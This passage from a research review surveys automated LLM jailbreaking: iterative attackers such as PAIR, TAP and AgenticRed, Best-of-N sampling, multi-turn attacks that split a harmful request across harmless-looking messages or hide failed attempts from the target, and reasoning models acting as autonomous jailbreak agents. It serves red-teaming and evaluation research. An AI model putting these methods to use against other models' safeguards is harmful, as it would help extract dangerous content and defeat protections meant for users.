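JSB still worked well with a weaker attacker. When Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker, JSB's success rate against one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. This fits the idea that explicit guidance can make up for an attacker's weak reasoning, although JSB's guidance includes ready-made approaches as well as diagnoses.

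### Letting a model design the loop

People designed all the loops described so far. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, January 2026) uses GPT-5 as the designer instead. GPT-5 reads an archive of attacking systems, written as computer programs, along with each one's success rate. It then writes new programs, which can call an attacker model, the target and a judge in any arrangement.

The archive began with two systems. One had a model revise its own work, and the other was a version of Adversarial Reasoning that uses the judge's token probabilities instead of the target's. Its loss is the judge's confidence that an attempt has failed. The attacker can run the judge on its own hardware, so the target can remain a black box.

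In each generation, GPT-5 writes three programs. AgenticRed tries each on 16 requests, then tests the best one on 50 and adds it to the archive. It also passes on a record of failed prompts so that later programs don't repeat them. Ten generations took about five days and cost between $500 and $1,000, mostly for computing hardware.

On HarmBench requests, the best resulting systems succeeded 96% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. Adversarial Reasoning scored 60%, 88% and 80% on the same models. The best system treats prompts as a population, combining and altering the most successful ones. It also borrows heavily from published techniques.

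Many of the jailbreaks counted in the 96% probably yielded poor or incomplete answers. Yuan and colleagues also graded the replies with StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a reply is for the harmful purpose on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average on Llama-2-7B was 0.58. PAIR's average was 0.05, so AgenticRed's lead does not depend on the choice of judge. Five people also reviewed a sample of 200 replies, and their majority verdict confirmed 91% of those that HarmBench's classifier had labelled as jailbreaks.

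They then ran the finished systems unchanged against commercial models. The table compares a system designed against Llama-2-7B with one designed against Qwen3-8B. Its query figures are averages per successful attack.

| Target | Llama-2 design: success | Llama-2 design: queries | Qwen3 design: success | Qwen3 design: queries | PAIR: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 | 70% | 52 | 72.5% |
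| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 | 44% | 85 | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 45 | 90% | 33 | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 | 44% | 53 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 957 | 54% | 55 | 3% |

The more successful design used far more queries, especially on the Claude models. The other design used fewer than PAIR's default maximum of 90 and did no better than PAIR on GPT-5.1. These comparisons are rough because Yuan and colleagues copied the PAIR figures from another paper instead of running PAIR themselves. Sabbaghi and colleagues had measured a 20% success rate for PAIR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly seven times the figure Yuan and colleagues used.

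AgenticRed also depended on earlier human work. When Yuan and colleagues left the version of Adversarial Reasoning out of the starting archive, the designs stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, the new systems were only slightly better than the ones it started with. Designs from different generations also resembled one another, perhaps because GPT-5 drew on the same literature each time.

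### Do critics and debates help?

A fair test of a critic would run the same attacker on the same goals with the same number of queries, once with the critic and once without. No published study seems to have done exactly this, but several have come close.

Sabbaghi and colleagues took ten requests on which their attack had succeeded after more than one round, and reran it after changing the order of the ranked prompts given to the critic. The attack succeeded on five requests with the order reversed and on four with it shuffled. The critic evidently made some use of the ranking, but because the attack had succeeded on all ten requests the first time, a second run with the correct order might also have failed on some of them.

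*Metis* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a bare score and a written diagnosis. The attack holds a conversation with the target, and after each turn an evaluator gives the attacker a score, the reasons for it and a suggestion. When Zhou and colleagues removed everything but the score, success on HarmBench fell from 86% to 46% on Claude 3.7 and from 93% to 72% on GPT-4o. On Llama-3-8B it barely changed, from 88% to 86%, so the written feedback may matter most on well-defended targets. However, Zhou and colleagues also used the evaluator to count successful attacks, so changing it could have altered the count as well as the attack. Its verdicts matched those of human experts only 76.8% of the time.

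Feedback can also be made richer without a critic model. *MEEA* (2025), another multi-turn attack, adds numerical measures of toxicity and of similarity in meaning to the judge's score. Without them, its success rate fell from about 95% to about 77%. The defence *D-Judge* (2026) instead makes the attacker's feedback less accurate. It rewords the target's replies so that the attacker's judge misjudges them, which cut one multi-turn attack's success rate from 72.2% to 17.0%.

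In the most carefully controlled study, *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested where to place the critic. They attacked agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Some attacks gave the agent a harmful instruction directly, and others hid one in material it would read. An attack counted as a success only if the agent's actions left the simulated software in the state the attacker wanted. In each comparison, the same underlying model served as target, critic and attacker.

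With a separate critic and a separate attacker, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 63.2% when the target itself was asked the critic's questions in the same session as the failed attack. The target could then draw on everything it had seen and, where the software exposed it, its own earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning lowered success by between 6 and 17 percentage points. This method requires more than ordinary black-box access, because the attacker must be able to question the target within the session it has just attacked.

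Kang and colleagues also had the target write the next attack on itself. Success dropped to 46.2%, partly because the target refused in 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker wrote the attacks. The drop may not apply to every model. On GPT-5.5, using the target only as a critic again worked best, but having it also write the attacks beat the fully separate arrangement in three of four settings.

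Kang and colleagues did not test a version without a critic or report how many attempts each attack was allowed. Their results therefore show that one kind of critic works better than another, but not whether either improves on an attacker that simply reads the replies, as PAIR's does.

There appears to be no controlled evidence on debate among attackers. The dialectic method of Yu, Zhou and colleagues sets an attacker against a defender, rather than having several attackers argue over how to proceed. Other work makes the debating models the target. *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (2025) found groups of debating models easier to jailbreak than single models, whereas MADBench found them slightly harder.

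Before building AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues tried a general-purpose debate system as an attacker, and it scored 0% on Llama-2-7B. But the debaters could not see the target's replies or the judge's verdicts, so they had no feedback to learn from. A single model revising its own work, also without this feedback, scored 6%.

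## Does refinement do more than extra attempts would?

An attacker model that sends 90 prompts may succeed because it learns from the replies, or just because it gets 90 attempts. If only the number of attempts matters, a program that ignored every reply would do just as well, and much of the advantage of later methods that add critics and search trees would come from making more attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

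The formula for PAIR's parallel streams, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, when each has a chance p of success and nothing is learned from earlier attempts. If p is 3%, the chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.97^90, or about 6%, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

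Real goals differ in difficulty, which makes repetition less effective than the formula predicts. Suppose half the goals have a 6% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 3%, but 90 attempts now succeed on only about half of the goals. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on Vicuna. A fixed jailbreak template worked on 32% of 50 requests when they sampled one reply to each, and on 66% with five replies, compared with the 85% the formula predicts.

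The average can also hide changes that matter. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from Llama-2 models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as sampling became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

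Attempts are not independent either. An attacker model may keep returning to the same idea, and a target at temperature zero gives the same reply to a repeated prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies for each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. The closer the result is to 1, the fewer attempts were wasted on repeated replies.

Feedback also makes attempts depend on one another, this time on purpose. The attacker should be able to use each failure to improve its next prompt. If it can, a refinement loop should succeed on more goals than the same number of fresh attempts by the same attacker.

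### Early successes and deep streams

In PAIR, feedback can help only from a stream's second prompt onwards. When Chao and colleagues let streams run for up to 12 rounds against Vicuna, most successes came in the first two rounds, and further rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker kept repeating itself.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found the same pattern on much newer models: successes usually came within one or two refinement steps. TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. (These counts differ from the study's final totals.) Each model faced 7,826 requests. On Fable 5, the first step succeeded on 3.2% of them, and the next two steps together succeeded on 3.0% of those that remained. If this version of TAP branches as the original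 does, the first step sends at most three prompts per request and the next two send up to 21, so the later prompts succeeded far less often despite the feedback.

The early clustering of successes shows that refinement contributes little to most of them, but it doesn't show whether refinement helps on the hard requests. The easiest requests succeed first under any method, so later prompts are tried only on the harder ones. Early successes are also common in attacks that use no feedback. In Best-of-N sampling, which sends random variations of one request, more than half of the successes on Claude and GPT models came in the first 100 of 10,000 attempts.

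Chao and colleagues also tested PAIR without the attacker's written self-assessment. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, reducing success to 76%. The six-point drop could easily be chance, since PAIR scored 88% in the main test with the same attacker and target. More importantly, the attacker still received every reply and score, so the test measured the value of writing down an assessment, not the value of feedback. Vicuna is also so easy to jailbreak that refinement can add little.

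### Can a loop keep improving?

PAIR may make poor use of its later rounds. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended it from 3 rounds to 15 and compared it with Adversarial Reasoning, which uses the target's token probabilities to rank failed prompts. On Llama-2-7B, only two of PAIR's successful jailbreaks, or 11%, came after the third round, compared with about 11, or 37%, for Adversarial Reasoning. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks, 57% of Adversarial Reasoning's successes came after the third round.

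After a few refusals, PAIR's attacker seems to start changing the request to avoid another refusal, until the prompt no longer asks for what it was meant to obtain. This would explain why TAP's topic check saves so many queries.

The late successes show that a refinement loop can keep finding jailbreaks well after PAIR has stalled. They are weaker evidence of learning, because Adversarial Reasoning also sends 16 prompts per round. Its last 12 rounds therefore add 192 attempts, which might have produced some of the 11 late successes even without any criticism.

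Sabbaghi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For ten tasks, they calculated how likely the attacker was to write each of its earlier prompts before and after the critic's feedback changed its instructions. On average, the feedback shifted the attacker towards the prompts that had brought the target closer to complying, and away from most of the others, so the attacker was evidently learning something about the target. But the experiment measured a numerical proxy for success, and a prompt that scores better on it can still fail.

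### Attacks without feedback

The simplest control is to send the same request repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B with no jailbreak, and none succeeded on a single try. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, according to a language-model judge. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand.

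In the same study, PAIR succeeded on four requests (8%) with a limit of nine queries. If 100 plain repeats succeed on half of the requests, the formula gives about 6% for nine repeats, or more if the requests differ in difficulty. PAIR's result is therefore no clear improvement on asking the same question nine times. This is a rough comparison on one small, old model, but few papers on iterative attacks include even a rough baseline.

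Chouldechova and colleagues obtained a higher figure on the same model, with 83% of 160 requests succeeding at least once in 50 repeats. An earlier study had reported 88% on these requests for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues used a very high temperature of 2.0. They also note that many of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, including one for tips on dating apps. Even so, they sensibly propose that a new attack that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition.

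Best-of-N sampling is a stronger control because it varies the wording. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of each request and ignored the replies, except to stop after a success. With 10,000 attempts per request, this worked on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With 500 attempts on three leading models, Best-of-N succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating the request unchanged.

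Luck played a large part in individual successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful.

At budgets close to PAIR's, the iterative attacks PAIR and TAP did better than Best-of-N on GPT-4o and worse on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N, with 100 attempts, reached 50% on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured 62% and 20% for PAIR, and 88% and 28% for TAP. Both studies drew on HarmBench, but Sabbaghi and colleagues used only 50 requests and a judge that rejects vague or minimal answers, whereas Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant harmful information as a success. Some of Best-of-N's lead on Claude may come from that looser standard. Even so, Best-of-N is clearly a serious competitor, although it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

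The Best-of-N results also show how much goals differ. If every request to Claude had been equally difficult, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would have become more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rate was 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues described this slow growth with a power law,

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. They used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final rates, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

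More recent work has focused on explaining that curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success and models the variation in that chance with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law and attributes the departure at large N to the limited size of the test sets. Forecasts far beyond the measured number of attempts therefore need caution.

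Franco's study of Claude models also compares TAP with a single persuasive rewrite, which uses no feedback and had fewer attempts. On Fable 5.1, the rewrite succeeded 7.63% of the time and TAP 8.75%, so neither the feedback nor the extra attempts added much. On Fable 5, the rewrite succeeded only 0.42% of the time and TAP 5.02%, but that gap could come from either the feedback or the extra attempts.

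### What a fair test would need

Many published comparisons give one method more attempts than another. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns of conversation against 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time if all goals were equally hard. Goals probably vary in difficulty, so plain repetition would do somewhat worse, but the comparison cannot show how much adaptation contributed. Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme case: one method scored 89% by taking the best of 392 replies, while GCG scored 31% from a single reply.

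A simple control for PAIR would be to run 90 streams of one round each instead of the default 30 streams of three. Both setups allow up to 90 queries with the same attacker and instructions, but in the control no prompt would benefit from an earlier reply, so any reliable difference would be the effect of feedback. No published study seems to report this comparison.

A critic takes computing time, so a comparison that matches only the number of queries may still be unfair. An attacker whose account might be blocked after too many refusals will care most about queries, while a developer testing its own model will care more about total computation. A study should therefore compare methods at equal queries and then at equal computation, and report success at several budgets, since one method may do better at small budgets and another at large ones.

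Both versions also need the same judge, preferably one that did not guide the attack. Errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as successes do, so a method that makes more attempts gives the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it will report a jailbreak for about 40% of goals after 50 failed attempts at each.

Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared the fixed template with an attack that repeatedly rephrases a refused request. With one reply for the template and up to 25 for the rephrasing attack, rephrasing led by 64% to 32%. With up to five replies each, the template led by 66% to 16%. The second result is not clear evidence against refinement, because the two attacks differ greatly in their starting prompts as well as in their use of feedback. The rephrasing attack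 also went from five streams to one, so it lost the benefit of fresh starts.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *MT-JailBench*, though they tested attacks that hold a conversation with the target. They ran five such attacks on four models, first with up to 50 exchanges and then with a limit of ten and no restarts. The success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch between several planned approaches, fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The rate for Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy, changed by five points or less.

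They then swapped parts between attacks while holding the budget and judge fixed. The part that writes the prompts mattered most, and the part that repairs a failed prompt made a moderate difference. Feedback may still matter, because the two strongest attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, write every new prompt after reading the conversation so far, while the other three plan their prompts in advance. Reading the replies may therefore help more in choosing the next step of a conversation than in rewording a prompt that has just failed.

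## What changes when the attacker argues with the target over many turns?

In PAIR, the target's reply depends only on the latest prompt, as q_T(R | P) indicates. In a multi-turn attack, it also depends on the exchange so far, including the target's own earlier answers. The reply at turn t comes from

q_T(R_t | H_{t−1}, P_t), where H_{t−1} = (P₁, R₁, …, P_{t−1}, R_{t−1}).

The attacker can use early messages to get an answer that makes a later message more likely to succeed, so it no longer needs one prompt that works by itself.

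### Why a check on single messages can miss the attack

A filter that checks one message at a time works best when that message states the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. Even the last message may pass if its meaning depends on earlier ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) therefore argues that a detector must consider the dialogue history. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, attacks with more turns succeeded more often, although the single-turn attacks used for comparison came from a different method.

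Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, isolated the effect of conversation history more cleanly. They sent seven models a fixed script of five messages on each of 1,500 topics, then sent the fifth message alone in a new conversation. On the 1,000 topics about illegal activities, the earlier messages raised the success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% on GPT-4o Mini, from 27.4% to 59.4% on GPT-4o and from 28.9% to 43.9% on GPT-5. They made almost no difference on Claude 3 Haiku (0.1% to 1.7%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.3% to 0.2%). On the other 500 topics, which involved requests for offensive content, the effect was inconsistent, and GPT-4o complied less often with the history than without it.

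The script never changed in response to the target, so these gains came from the conversation history rather than the attacker's skill. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest checking the final message again without its history. That would help when the final message contains the whole request, as theirs did, but not when the attacker splits the request across several messages.

### Memory can also help the target

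When a target keeps the conversation in its context, the attacker's failed attempts stay there too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of this on simulated office and software tasks, in which the attacker tried, for example, to make the target leak a password or approve something it should reject. These are security failures, not jailbreaks in the strict sense. With the same attacker instructions, 57.4% of attacks succeeded when the target started afresh each round, and 31.5% when it kept the earlier rounds. The rate fell further, to 14.8%, when the attacker had instructions written for a continuing dialogue.

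They also varied the attacker's memory. An attacker that could read its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while one without that history succeeded in none, with up to 15 attempts each. This is close to the comparison that PAIR lacks, and it suggests that feedback helps, though it covers only three tasks, of a different kind from PAIR's.

An attacker can learn from its failed attempts while hiding them from the target. A commercial model accessed through an API usually keeps no record of the conversation itself. The customer's software sends the full conversation with each new message, and it can leave parts out. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang et al., 2026) introduces an attack called R³ that exploits this. When a message fails to raise the judge's score, the program deletes that exchange from the target's history, but the attacker keeps a short summary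 of what it tried and why it failed.

On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, R³ succeeded 42.2% of the time over five runs of up to 20 queries each. Three earlier multi-turn attacks reached at most 15.6% under the same limits. Novikova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the attacker's record of failures. However, the scores for the earlier attacks look low. One of them, ActorAttack, scored at most 13.3% in this test, whereas X-Teaming reports 84.5% for it on the same model and benchmark. The tests used different attacker models and judges, so R³'s lead may not carry over to other set-ups.

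### Four reasoning models, left to themselves

Most multi-turn attacks surround the attacker model with other software. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) used almost none. Its attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before they answer. Each attacker received one set of instructions containing the goal, then talked to the target for ten turns without further supervision. Every conversation opened with a neutral greeting.

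The study used four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B) and nine targets. The 70 requests covered seven areas: violence, cybercrime, other illegal activities, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. Grok 3 generated the requests, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each attacker had one conversation with each target about each request, and the targets produced 25,200 replies in total.

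Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the scores. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak, so a reply presumably needed a 5 from every judge.

The abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any point. Each request had 36 conversations, or 360 replies, in which this could happen, so the figure does not measure how often a typical attacker succeeds against a typical target.

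The rates for each model also pool results. For each request, an attacker counts as successful if it broke at least one target, and a target counts as broken if at least one attacker succeeded against it. The article's main text gives these rates for all four attackers and seven of the targets.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top-scoring reply (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | attacker | 63 | 90% |
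| Grok 3 Mini | attacker | 61 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | attacker | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | attacker | 9 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | target | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | target | 50 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | target | 43 | 61% |
| o4-mini | target | 24 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | target | 23 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | target | 2 | 3% |

Hagendorff and colleagues put the results for individual pairings in a supplement, but the pooled rates limit what those results can be. A pairing can't succeed on more requests than its attacker did across all targets, or than all the attackers did against its target. No attacker broke Claude 4 Sonnet on more than two requests, and Qwen3 235B succeeded on at most nine against any one target. The four attackers together broke DeepSeek-V3 on 63 requests, so the best of them broke it on at least 16. The rates are much lower when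 counted by reply instead of by request. In cybercrime, the area with the most jailbreaks, 7.89% of replies earned the top score, compared with 2.31% for drugs.

With only 70 requests, the rates are also imprecise. In the preprint, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 50% to 72% for GPT-4o. Claude's lead over the other targets is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rank o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B against each other.

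### What the controls establish

In the first control experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues put each request to the targets directly. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3, the worst performer, received the maximum score on 4.28% of requests. The conversations produced material that the direct requests did not. But each target had one chance to fail in the control and 40 in the main experiment, so part of the difference comes from the number of attempts.

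The second control replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, using the same instructions. On a random subset of the requests, only four of 900 replies earned the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. One ordinary model is weak evidence for that, especially as the reasoning model Qwen3 235B did worse by another measure. Its conversations had an average harm score of 0.55, compared with 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3's. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes mistakenly switched roles and began defending against the jailbreak.

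The attackers were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. Their instructions included advice on handling refusals and persuading the target. Briefly telling them to jailbreak the target without this advice did not appear to work. They mostly used the methods they were given and showed little creativity beyond them. The study shows that one well-tested page of instructions can replace a good deal of software. This is still worrying because anyone who obtains such a page can reuse it.

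Some of the scoring is hard to verify. The judges' scores were consistent overall and closely tracked the researchers' scores on a sample of 100 replies. But exact agreement between judges was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement), which matters because the success rate depends on which replies get a 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, while Grok 3 wrote the requests, judged the replies and was also a target. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of the harmful instructions by hand but could not confirm that they were accurate. They share the attacker's instructions and the requests only with researchers who ask, which is sensible but slows independent replication.

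They tested one countermeasure, which was to add a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful content. With the reminder in place and DeepSeek-R1 attacking, five of 900 replies received the top score. They did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests.

### X-Teaming's division of work

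Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, took the opposite approach and divided the attack among four roles.

1. The planner, GPT-4o, writes a varied set of plans for each goal, each one an outline of a whole conversation.
2. The attacker, Qwen2.5-32B, follows one plan and writes the next message, using the conversation so far and the scores.
3. The verifier, also GPT-4o, scores the target's reply from 1 to 5. A 5 ends the attack as a success.
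4. If the score has dropped since the previous turn, the prompt optimiser rewrites the message, up to four times. Otherwise the attacker moves to the next stage of the plan.

If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it based on the replies. The standard set-up tries ten plans of up to seven turns. Rahman and colleagues used 50 plans of up to ten turns for the two Claude models. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, alongside their figures for ActorAttack.

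| Target | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% (larger search) | 66.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2% (larger search) | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% |

The newer Claude model was the easier of the two to break, so resistance does not improve automatically from one version to the next.

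These rates also pool several attempts. *SEMA* (2026) notes that X-Teaming counts a request as a success if any of ten plans works, so its reported rate is in effect the chance of success in ten tries. Stopping at the verifier's first approval can inflate the rate further, because some approvals are mistakes. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues capped X-Teaming at ten exchanges without restarts and required three judges to agree. Its success rate fell from 87.9% to 59.8% on GPT-4o and from 56.6% to 25.2% on GPT-5. Under the same conditions, Crescendo, a simpler attack with no planner, scored higher than X-Teaming on GPT-4o (67.3%) but lower on GPT-5 (18.3%). The planner may therefore help more against well-defended targets, though two models are weak evidence for that.

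Rahman and colleagues also varied the size of the search against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training on conversations. Without the optimiser, going from 10 plans to 40 raised success from 70.7% to 97.6%. With 10 plans, letting the optimiser rewrite each message once raised it to 92.7%. Both changes give the attack more attempts as well as better ones. The percentages fit a test set of just 41 requests, so the results are noisy. For example, success was 92.7% with eight turns but 87.8% with ten.

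A long conversation may contain messages that the attack did not need. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) deleted the earliest messages from successful X-Teaming conversations and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation. They looked for the shortest remaining sequence that reached about the same score. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks, this sequence averaged 51% of the original length. More than half of the two-turn successes worked with the last message alone. The attacker may still have needed the deleted messages to write the later ones, because it read the target's replies to them first.

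Earlier messages can hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Continuing the full conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six targets. Returning to the most promising turn, with only the messages needed to reach it, raised the rate by 17.4 points, although finding those messages took extra queries. Among the newer models tested, X-Teaming's success rate after the first five turns was 13.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

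### Training on the attacker's conversations

Rahman and colleagues used their attack to build a training set called XGuard-Train. Starting from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories, they generated 30,000 conversations and, where the attack had succeeded, replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on general instruction data, either alone or combined with about 14,000 of these conversations. For comparison, they trained other copies on SafeMTData, an older and much smaller collection made with ActorAttack.

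On Llama, X-Teaming's success rate was 80.5% after general training alone. For the model trained on XGuard-Train, the paper reports 22.6% in the text but 52.2% in the results table, where the higher figure comes from a larger search of 50 plans and ten turns, according to a note. If so, the training greatly reduced the success rate of the standard attack, but a more persistent attacker undid much of that reduction. On Qwen, the rate fell from 79.2% to 40.9%.

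Each dataset protected best against the attack that had produced it. ActorAttack succeeded on 8.9% of requests against the Llama model trained on SafeMTData and 18.9% against the one trained on XGuard-Train, while X-Teaming succeeded more often against the SafeMTData model. On Qwen, XGuard-Train only reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 18.2%. The models may have learned to recognise a particular style of conversation more than harmful intent in general. Scores on general knowledge tests held up, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 63%.

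*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested whether such training needs the whole conversation. Its method repairs the parts of a model that an attack exploits. A repair based on single messages raised the open model OLMoE's harmlessness score under X-Teaming from zero to 0.20 out of 1. A version that used the accumulated conversation reached 0.45 to 0.55, but the attack still succeeded about half the time.

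### Do better reasoners make better attackers?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn that as models get better at reasoning and planning, people can use them to break the safety training of earlier, less capable models. A new generation may therefore make deployed models less safe overall, which they call "alignment regression". The term does not mean that a model's own safety training decays. Their experiment illustrates the idea but does not measure a trend, because it did not compare successive generations of attackers.

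Panfilov and colleagues provide better evidence, because they varied the attacker and the target separately. Higher scores on the MMLU-Pro exam went with more success as an attacker, but also with more resistance as a target. Across the 29 targets, success dropped quickly once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues express this through the gap between the two exam scores, a for the attacker and t for the target:

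δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. For the median target, the fitted line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ = 0 and the predicted success rate is about 31%. The predicted rate is about 72% if the attacker scores 73% and the target 50%, and about 7% if those scores are swapped.

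On this account, alignment regression is only one of two effects. A model that stays in service unchanged becomes easier to break as stronger attackers appear, especially open models whose safety training anyone can remove. But a new model is harder for existing attackers, including human testers, to break. Whether attacks in general become easier depends on whether attackers or targets are improving faster.

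Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training, so Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the median line. Of their four attack methods, only Crescendo uses a multi-turn conversation with the target. With equal numbers of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, though it did better on the more robust targets.

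None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment were ordinary models, and MMLU-Pro measures knowledge as well as reasoning. The main evidence that reasoning itself gives an advantage is still the comparison with DeepSeek-V3. A fairer test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, using the same instructions and number of attempts.

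How an attacker organises its information can also matter more than the size of its model. In Novikova and colleagues' experiment, R³ with the smaller of two Mistral models succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, more than twice the best result of any rival attack using the larger one. With the same kind of memory, the larger model reached 42.2%.

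## What happens when the attacker is trained or works as an agent?

PAIR's attacker model retains nothing between goals, because each goal starts with an empty history and the model's weights don't change. Reinforcement learning can carry lessons over to later attacks by adjusting the weights after each success or failure. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way in 2022, but against a fixed target. More recent systems train the target too, or give a capable model the tools and time to run a long series of attacks on its own.

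### Self-play and its two rewards

In self-play, an attacker and a defender improve by training against each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacker this way. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn the full reward by refusing to do anything.

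Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set out such rewards in more detail. They work at Microsoft, and their method, AdvGRPO, applies self-play to jailbreaks. A judge model, GPT-4.1, gives each reply a score A between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful goal. The attacker receives A and the defender receives 1 − A, so a gain for one is a loss for the other. The defender also gets harmless requests, on which it earns a helpfulness score H. Its training maximises

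E_harmful[1 − A] + E_harmless[H],

where each E is an average over one kind of request. A defender that refused everything would score about 1 on the first term and 0 on the second. An ideal one would score 1 on both.

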